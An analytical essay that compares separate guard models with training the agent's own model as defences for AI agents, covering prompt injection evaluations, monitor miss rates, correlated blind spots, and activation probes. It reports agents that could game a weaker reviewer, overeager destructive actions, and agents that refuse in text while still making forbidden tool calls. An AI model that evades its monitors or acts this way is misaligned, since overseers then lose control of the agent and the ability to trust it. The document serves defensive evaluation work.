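Written rules can make a guard's job easier. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard with 4 billion parameters to look up the rule that fits a session before judging it. In their example, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a test database. The agent finds the credentials in a file and emails them to an outside contractor. The guard reads short descriptions of the rules and selects the one on external messages. It then retrieves the full text, which forbids sending secrets outside without the user's explicit confirmation, and labels the session unsafe.

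The training data are synthetic sessions, each paired with a rule, a label and an explanation. The researchers first trained the guard on 5,000 demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,400 more sessions, rewarding the guard for reaching a correct verdict, selecting the right rule and, to a small extent, using the right format. They shuffled the rules and added decoys so that the guard couldn't learn to rely on a rule's position or number.

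The table compares its F1 scores with those of 19 other models on six benchmarks. The last row gives the score of a hypothetical guard that flags every session.

| Guard | ATBench | R-Judge | OpenAgentSafety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePolicy-4B | 99.4 | 82.2 | 62.8 | 88.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.5 | 86.3 | 52.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 | 87.4 | 55.6 | 83.1 |
| AgentDoG-4B, a guard for agents | 87.9 | 80.2 | 49.0 | 79.7 |
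| Qwen3-4B, RePolicy's base model | 75.8 | 63.1 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| Llama Guard 4, a chat guard | 50.1 | 39.8 | 12.4 | 42.2 |
| Flagging every session | 66.7 | 72.2 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

A small model with the right training can evidently match much larger ones on these tests. Training raised the average score by nearly 30 points, almost all of it from the demonstrations.

The comparison with the large models was uneven, though. RePolicy and the other guards designed to use a library of rules had one, but the general models got only a short instruction to judge safety. The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex work from detailed written policies, so Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 might have done better with the same library.

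The scoring also favours guards that flag a lot, because 74% of the sessions are unsafe and one benchmark contains only unsafe ones. A guard that flagged every session would have beaten the average scores of AgentDoG and most of the general models. On OpenAgentSafety, which records agents using real browsers, files and shells, it would have beaten every guard in the comparison. RePolicy's score on that benchmark fell from 72.2 after training on the demonstrations to 62.8 after reinforcement learning, although its other five scores rose. More training on synthetic sessions may have made it worse at judging sessions that involve real tools.

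RePolicy also assumes that the library contains a suitable rule. Adding rules helped until the library held about 40, but neither the guard nor the large models were tested with missing, outdated or conflicting rules. Jiang and colleagues advise against relying on the guard alone where the stakes are high.

Using several small guards can also narrow each one's job. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a system in which a router identifies the kinds of threat a conversation may involve and passes the conversation to a guard trained for each kind. The router, like the guards, then has to recognise unfamiliar threats.

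### Where small guards fail

Small guards can fail when only the format of the content they check changes. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, the AI company Mozilla.ai tested ten small injection detectors on attacks hidden in emails and in tables. One detector, Sentinel, caught 82% of the attacks in emails but 2% of those in tables. PIGuard was the only detector that did well on both, catching 96% in emails and 94% in tables.

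The published figures imply that PIGuard wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless examples, far too many for a scanner that reads every email. Those examples were ordinary prompts from a chat dataset, not emails or tables, so the test doesn't show how often PIGuard would flag a manager's legitimate request.

Mozilla.ai also tested whether two small models, GLIDER and FlowJudge, could recognise faulty tool calls, such as a call with missing details or one unrelated to the request. Both models were trained to grade text against written criteria, but not to check tool calls. GLIDER caught 32% of the faulty calls and FlowJudge caught 4%. Three worked examples raised FlowJudge's rate to 52%, but its verdicts often changed between runs on the same data. In one run, FlowJudge found that a correct call met every criterion, then marked it down because it didn't contain the words "the day before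 yesterday".

Mozilla.ai didn't test a large model on the same calls, so these failures don't show that size was the problem. A lack of task-specific training is at least as likely a cause, since neither grader was built for this work. General-purpose training may not make up for that. When Sun and colleagues put an ordinary 9-billion-parameter model into TRIAD, it tended to block plans that needed only a correction. Tri-Guard had been trained to distinguish such plans from those that should be blocked.

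### The models that OpenAI and Anthropic chose

OpenAI's Auto-review launched on GPT-5.4, and the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode now runs on Sonnet 5. Neither company uses a small specialised guard to approve its coding agent's actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted, but give no figures.

The guard in these products doesn't have to be the strongest model available. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line, so a user who runs Claude Code on the larger Opus may have a less capable model checking the agent's work. But both companies chose models that can follow a long conversation and a detailed policy. That ability is relevant to auto mode's main weakness, misjudging the user's consent.

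Anthropic sets a lower standard for scanning tool results, which it says "a small, fast model" can do. The scanner only has to detect text that tries to redirect the agent, not determine what the user authorised. Sentinel's failure on tables suggests that a company should still test such a scanner on every format its agent reads.

A capable agent might also learn to get its requests past a weaker reviewer. OpenAI watches for signs that Codex is trying to game Auto-review, and ends the agent's turn after repeated refusals partly for this reason. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how often it happens.

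### When the agent and its guard make the same mistake

A second model adds little protection if it fails on the same inputs as the first. Suppose that an agent falls for a share $a$ of attacks and that its guard would miss a share $g$ of them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure, the share of attacks that get past both is

$$ag + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,g(1-g)}.$$

With $a = 5\%$ and $g = 10\%$, 0.5% of attacks would get through if the two models failed independently. A correlation of 0.3 between their failures would raise this to about 2.5%, five times as many, even if each model's own failure rate stayed the same.

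Two models from the same family share much of their training, so they may well make the same mistakes. If the agent takes "clean up" as permission to delete files, a guard built on a similar model may read the phrase the same way.

In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the 52 real overeager actions were all mistakes that Claude had made. The guard, also a Claude model, missed them about three times as often as it missed synthetic examples of data theft. This could be because the two models share a blind spot or because real cases are more ambiguous. Testing another developer's guard on the same 52 actions would help separate the two explanations.

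Using a guard from a different model family than the agent may help only partly. The attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the prompt injection competition often worked on other developers' models too. But those models were acting as agents, and a guard asked to look for attacks might resist them better.

Another remedy is to restrict what the guard reads, as auto mode does. This removes an input that the guard shares with the agent, but both models still read the user's vague request, and any tendency they have to make the same judgements remains.

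Specialised guards can also share blind spots. Jiao and Anderson took pairs of sessions from TraceSafe that were identical except for the description of the tool the agent called. In the unsafe version, the description lacked a detail, such as the unit of a parameter. They tested Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and AgentDoG, which have different training and come from two model families. None of the three rated the unsafe session riskier more often than chance. These cases are unusual because the agent's call is the same in both versions, but they show that guards can fail together without sharing a base model.

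### Reading a model's internal activations

The information these guards failed to report was still present inside them. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next word. Jiao and Anderson found that a simple calculation on the activations could pick out the unsafe session in up to 94% of the pairs for the guards and up to 98% for ordinary models of similar size. When they removed the same kind of detail from a tool that the agent never called, the calculation did no better than chance.

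This suggests that small guards sometimes fail because their verdicts don't use information already present in the model, so a bigger model may not be the only solution. But the calculation may have learned to detect that the called tool had an incomplete description, rather than what made the call dangerous.

Jiao and Anderson built a guard called TACIT on this finding. It works as follows:

1. The software feeds the full record of a session to an ordinary model, such as Qwen3-4B. The model's weights stay as they were, and it doesn't write an answer.
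2. The software takes the activations from one layer, either at the end of the record or averaged over the whole of it. These form a vector $x$.
3. A classifier, known as a linear probe, converts the vector into a probability that the session is unsafe,

$$s = \sigma(u \cdot x + c),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in SecAlign's loss. Training on labelled sessions sets the weights $u$ and the constant $c$.

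The best layer in Qwen3-4B was the 22nd of 36, so later layers seem to lose some of the relevant information. Harmful content and unsafe tool use also corresponded to almost unrelated directions in the activations. That fits the poor results of chat guards on tool calls, since learning to recognise harmful content helps little with recognising unsafe tool use.

Another version of TACIT combines several layers. The table compares both versions with AgentDoG, the strongest of the three existing guards, by average F1 across six benchmarks. In this test, F1 weights safe and unsafe sessions equally.

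| Guard | TACIT trained on part of each benchmark | TACIT trained only on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT, one layer | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |

TACIT does much worse on unfamiliar material than the first column suggests. When Jiao and Anderson left a benchmark out of training, TACIT lost most of its lead over AgentDoG. On TraceSafe, it then scored 48.3, almost the same as Llama Guard 3's 48.2. With a Llama model in place of Qwen3-4B, the one-layer version fell behind AgentDoG on average.

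TACIT's lead in the first column comes partly from its training data. When Jiao and Anderson retrained all of Qwen3-4B on the same sessions, it scored about 84, between the two versions of TACIT. TACIT's more dependable advantage is speed. It judges a session in 40 milliseconds, compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard, because it doesn't have to generate text. The one-layer version also trained in about a sixth of the time of full retraining.

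As tested, TACIT is a separate guard because it reads the activations of its own model, not the agent's. But a developer could attach the same kind of probe to the agent's model, which already computes activations as it works. This design would fall between the two routes, because a separate classifier with no task to finish would make the decision using that model's representation of the session. Anthropic lists probes among its model-level defences, but customers who rent a closed model usually can't see its activations, so they can't add a probe.

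Moving the probe into the agent would also make the shared blind spot worse, since the probe can use only the information in the agent's activations. If an attack leads the agent's model to treat a stranger's instruction as the user's, the activations may contain the same mistake. Jiao and Anderson didn't test attackers who knew about the probe, and they scored complete sessions, so their results don't show how well the probe would stop an action before it runs.

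## How much a guard adds to a weak model and to a strong one

An attack on a guarded agent succeeds only if the agent's model yields to it and the guard then lets the resulting action through. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the guard in place, is therefore

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(\text{model yields}) \times P(\text{guard misses} \mid \text{model yields}).$$

The last factor is the guard's miss rate on the attacks that fooled the model. This can differ a lot from the miss rate the guard's developer publishes, which usually covers both weak and strong attacks.

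Multiplying the model's failure rate by the guard's miss rate understates the risk when both fail on the same attacks. If 1,000 attacks reach an email assistant, its model fails to resist 50, and the guard misses 10% of attacks overall, multiplying the rates predicts that five will succeed. But if the guard misses 30 of those 50, then 30 succeed, and in the worst case all 50 do.

The formula also shows why a guard usually helps a weak model more than a strong one, where "weak" means that the model often yields to attacks, however capable it is otherwise. A guard that stops 80% of the attacks that get past the model cuts a 20% success rate to 4%, but a 0.1% rate only to 0.02%. For the same number of attempts, the guard prevents 200 times as many successful attacks in the first case. It may also stop less than 80% of the attacks that get past a strong model, if only the best-disguised ones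 do.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran the most direct test of guards on a weaker and a stronger model. Anthropic commissioned and published the evaluation but did not have access to the attack scenarios. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, against each model. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

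Anthropic published percentages, which the table converts to counts. The row for Claude without a guard assumes that each of the three models had 720 attempts.

| Agent | Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None (Full Access mode) | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | None (permission checks off) | about 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
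| The same three models | Auto mode | 0 of 2,160 | 0% |

On these attacks, switching to a stronger model would have helped a user more than adding a guard to the weaker one. Switching GPT-5.6 Sol to Auto-review mode prevented 95 of the 137 attacks that had succeeded without it, or 69%, but attacks still succeeded about 60 times as often as against Claude models with no guard.

The evaluation could barely measure what auto mode adds to the Claude models, because only about two attacks succeeded without it. Even if auto mode had no effect, both successes would have occurred in the unguarded runs by chance about one time in four.

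Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, a test of this size would find no successes about one time in 20. But the ten attempts at each scenario are probably not independent. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

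Another of Anthropic's tests suggests how strongly successful attacks can cluster in certain scenarios. In the browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded. Independent attempts with that success rate would have broken about 40 of the 129 scenarios at least once, but the actual attempts broke 11, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.

### What else changed with the guard

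Each mode in the evaluation changed more than the guard. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Full Access removes the limits that Codex's sandbox normally enforces, so the fall from 137 successes to 42 reflects both the sandbox and the reviewer. The evaluation also doesn't separate the effect of auto mode's scanner from that of its classifier.

The 69% reduction is also far below the 99.3% of injection-driven actions that Auto-review refused in OpenAI's own tests. The attacks may have been harder than OpenAI's, and some may never have reached Auto-review. According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review checks a call to an outside tool only if the tool's annotations or the configured approval mode require approval. Trajectory Labs connected its own browser tools to both agents as outside tools. An attack that worked entirely through those tools could have succeeded without any review, and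 Anthropic doesn't report how often that happened.

Both agents used the same browser tools, which made the comparison more even but left out the protections in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. Reasoning effort also differed, with GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum and the Claude models at "high". OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may no longer apply.

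The choice of attacks is harder to assess. Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. Attacks tuned to one Claude model might work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to correct weaknesses it found in Opus 4.7. Either way, nobody revised the attacks in response to the models or guards being tested.

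That matters because defences of both kinds have done poorly under adaptive testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The blogger Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger has also found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, which Rehberger says works 80% of the time. We can't tell from one attack how often others succeed, but it shows that the upper limit of 0.4% applies only to attacks like those in the Trajectory Labs test.

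### The same safeguards on four Claude models

Anthropic's tests of its own models avoid some of these problems because the models come from one developer and run with the same safeguards. The system card for Opus 5 reports three tests. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguard was a scanner that checks tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, it was all of auto mode. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without and then with the safeguard, for models using extended thinking.

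| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |

In coding, the scanner cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 by about 70%. The proportional gain was therefore about the same for the strong models as for the weak one, but the absolute gain was far smaller, at 0.4 percentage points for Opus 5 compared with 4.9 for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was an exception because the scanner made almost no difference to it.

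The coding and computer-use results are consistent with Trajectory Labs' conclusion that a better model can reduce attack success more than a guard can. Opus 5 without the scanner had a lower attack success rate than Opus 4.8 with it. But in the browser test, Opus 4.8 with auto mode let through 0.08% of attempts, a smaller share than either Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 without it. So a strong model alone is not always safer than a weaker one with a guard.

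Several differences could explain the reversal. Auto mode's classifier makes it a stronger guard than the scanner alone, which the other two tests used. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks, while an automated attacker optimised directly on the scenarios in the computer-use test, where the scanner helped Opus 4.8 least. The browser comparison is also somewhat artificial because Anthropic ran it on Claude Cowork, a product that always uses a scanner in practice.

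A model can be strong in one setting and weak in another. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in coding and nearly the least resistant in the browser. A company choosing between a better model and a guard therefore needs results from the setting where its agent will work.

In an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic compared two generations of safeguards on four models, giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, attack success ranged from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 to 13.8% for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The original safeguards removed 22% of the successes against the two Sonnet models, but only about 8% against the small Haiku 4.5 and 5% against Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards removed between 80% and 86% against every model. Improving the guard evidently mattered more here than which model it protected.

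These percentages count attempts, and a guard can look less useful when a test instead counts the scenarios that a persistent attacker eventually breaks. In the computer-use test, the scanner cut successful attempts against Opus 5 from about 15 to 7 out of 2,800, but all the successes were in one scenario, which the attacker broke with or without the scanner. For Opus 4.8, the scanner lowered the share of successful attempts, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14.

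VentureBeat reports a similar test in which the older Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If the tests are comparable, replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 5 stopped the attack in ten scenarios, and adding safeguards to Opus 4.6 stopped it in three.

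Anthropic argues that auto mode's scanner and classifier fail independently, though an instruction close to the user's request might get past both. To test the claim, Anthropic would have to publish how often the classifier misses attacks that the scanner missed.

### Unsafe tool calls in RAIL Guard's test

The weakest model may not benefit most from a guard if the guard can't recognise that model's mistakes. *RAIL Guard* reports a July 2026 test in which four models worked through tool-call scenarios in finance, health records, email, databases and system administration. The researchers, who built the guard, ran the agents with no guard, with a check on the agent's text, with a check on each proposed tool call, and with a tool-call check that let the agent revise a blocked plan.

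The table shows the share of runs in which the agent made an unsafe tool call.

| Check | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Agent's text | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Tool call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Tool call, with revision | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

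GPT-5.3 made the most unsafe calls, but the full check reduced its rate by only 2.8 points, half as much as it reduced Gemini's. The same guard missed about 83% of GPT-5.3's unsafe calls and 42% of Gemini's. The miss rate in the residual-risk formula therefore depends on the agent being guarded, and a rate measured with one agent may not hold for another.

The results for single models are uncertain. The paper describes 400 scenarios per model, but its percentages and significance tests are consistent with 250. With 250, GPT-5.3 improves by only seven runs, which could be chance. The average improvement with the full check, from 10.6% to 7.1%, is more reliable. The differences between the three kinds of check are not statistically significant.

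The full check also worked much better for some kinds of work than for others. It cut unsafe calls involving health records to zero, but reduced those in system administration only from 21.5% to 16.5%.

The test also supports the view that safe text doesn't ensure safe tool calls. GPT-5.3's answers failed the researchers' standards for responsible AI less often than GPT-5.2's did (9.4% against 17.0%), but GPT-5.3 made twice as many unsafe tool calls. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's focus on coding agents made GPT-5.3 more willing to use tools in general.

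Unlike *Mind the GAP*, *RAIL Guard* found only one run, out of a reported 1,600 without a guard, in which an agent refused in text while making the forbidden call. Agents that acted unsafely usually did so openly. The researchers suggest that newer models, different scenarios or their stricter definition could explain the difference from *Mind the GAP*.

Checking the text worked unusually well for Claude, reducing unsafe calls from 8.0% to 2.4%. The researchers attribute this to Claude's tendency not to make calls that it has refused in text. That explanation is incomplete, since the guard can't prevent a call that Claude never makes. Either the check also found warning signs in text that accompanied real calls, or the two sets of runs differed by chance.

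### Ordinary mistakes in GuardianAgentBench

Guards can also catch mistakes when there is no attack. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 580 tasks in areas such as customer service, calendars and finance. The tools worked normally in 398 tasks. In the other 182, the researchers altered the tool results to contain errors, omit data, list several possible matches, include far too much text or carry an injected instruction. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether an agent does its job correctly.

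An agent passed a task only if it gave a correct answer and made the right tool calls in the right order. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 74.8%, on one of the three agent frameworks tested. Stronger models mostly failed because they left out a necessary call, such as checking a calendar for conflicts before adding an event. Weaker models more often chose the wrong tool or kept repeating a call.

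The researchers then added a guard that checks whether a call has valid arguments, whether the agent has skipped a necessary tool, and whether the call is relevant. The paper describes these checks as rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out all three. If a check fails, the agent gets feedback and up to two more tries.

The guard improved every model's score. The gains ranged from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised DeepSeek's score by 5.5 points, but changed the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro by less than half a point.

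The guard turned 30 of Opus 4.5's 151 failures into successes and caused failures on two of the 429 tasks that the agent had completed alone. The net gain was 28 tasks, or nearly a fifth of the original failures. DeepSeek, a much weaker agent, also gained about a fifth of its failures back, but GPT-5.2 Pro gained only about a tenth. Opus 4.5 benefited even though its guard, Sonnet 4.5, is from a smaller class of Claude models.

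However, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and judged the results. Its verdicts matched human ones in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but a guard and a judge running on the same model may apply similar standards of correctness, and the guard could steer agents towards answers the judge would mark correct. Naik and colleagues also didn't test whether Opus 4.5 would have done as well by checking its own calls and trying again, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the separate model.

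### What each route costs

The table gives published examples of the overhead of each route. They come from different tests and hardware, so they show the scale of the overhead but can't be used to rank the routes directly.

| Cost | Training the agent's model | Adding a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | None from an extra check | 0.6 seconds per call for StepGuard; with TRIAD the average step went from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds |
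| Tokens | None for an extra check | At least one more model call for most checks; three per step in GuardianAgentBench |
| False blocks | Can appear as refusals of legitimate requests | 0.4% of real tool calls for auto mode; about 2% in RAIL Guard's test |
| Training | 56 processor-hours for Meta-SecAlign's 70B model; far more for GPT-Red | About 8 processor-hours for StepGuard; none for a prompted guard |
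| Utility | 89.7% to 87.6% on AgentDojo for Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | With StepGuard, a gain of 1.0 point on AgentDojo and a loss of 6.6 on AgentDyn |

The delays from the two commercial guards are hard to compare. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is slower than Full Access, but don't say by how much. It is faster than manual approval, because Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often. Whether a guard slows an agent down therefore depends partly on whether a person would otherwise review the agent's actions or no one would.

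To reduce the delay, *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) applies an approach like TACIT's to prompt injection.

Anthropic says that auto mode's classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per call. In August 2026, the company stopped charging Claude Code users on several subscription plans for those tokens, but it still has to pay to run the guard.

False blocks add up over a long session. At auto mode's measured false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal by the classifier, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but that figure alone isn't enough to tell how many of the refusals stopped something dangerous.

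Lowering the false-positive rate can also make a guard useless against difficult attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, on a set that mixed real injections with harmless prompts containing similar language. With false positives held to 1%, the detector caught none of the injections, and at 5% it caught only 0.3%. A company should therefore ask for a guard's miss rate at the false-positive rate its users will tolerate.

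Task completion can rise or fall whether safety comes from the agent's own model or from a separate guard. Adding the guard in *RAIL Guard* hardly changed task completion, though the paper reports the rate as about 70% in the text and between 34% and 38% in a chart. GuardianAgentBench's guard raised completion because it corrected mistakes.

### A comparison at equal cost

The number of actions an agent takes affects which route is cheaper. Suppose that training the agent's model takes $T_m$ seconds of processor time, training a guard takes $T_g$, and each check takes $c$. The two routes use equal processor time after

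$$N = \frac{T_m - T_g}{c}$$

tool calls. With the figures for Meta-SecAlign and StepGuard, the difference in training is 48 processor-hours, or 172,800 seconds. At 0.6 seconds per check, the routes break even after 288,000 calls, which an agent system making 10,000 calls a day would reach in about a month.

This rough illustration assumes that a check occupies one processor for the full 0.6 seconds and that the processors are equally powerful. It leaves out staff time and the cost of making training data, and the break-even point changes if either model needs frequent retraining. It also doesn't compare how much harm each route prevents for the money.

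A fair experiment would build five agents from one open model: the original model, a retrained version, each of these with a guard, and the original model checking its own actions with the guard's share of the computing budget. Including the last agent would show whether a separate model is worth having. All except the unmodified agent would have the same total computing budget for training and a fixed number of tool calls, and the experimenters would adjust these four agents to complete the same share of legitimate tasks.

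Separate teams of attackers would then get the same time and money to break each agent. The test would also need to include overeager actions and misuse, since a defence that efficiently stops injection may do nothing to stop an agent from deleting a credentials file. The experimenters would record both the model's decision and the guard's verdict on every attempt, so they could measure how often the guard missed attacks that fooled the model instead of estimating this from two overall rates.

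No published study appears to have run this experiment. *ARGUS* (2026) comes close in one respect by comparing several defences on attack success, utility, refusals and token cost. But its agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, and it doesn't compare those defences with retraining the agent's model at equal cost. Zheng and colleagues compared StepGuard's results with Meta-SecAlign's, but the agents used different base models and the defences had different budgets.
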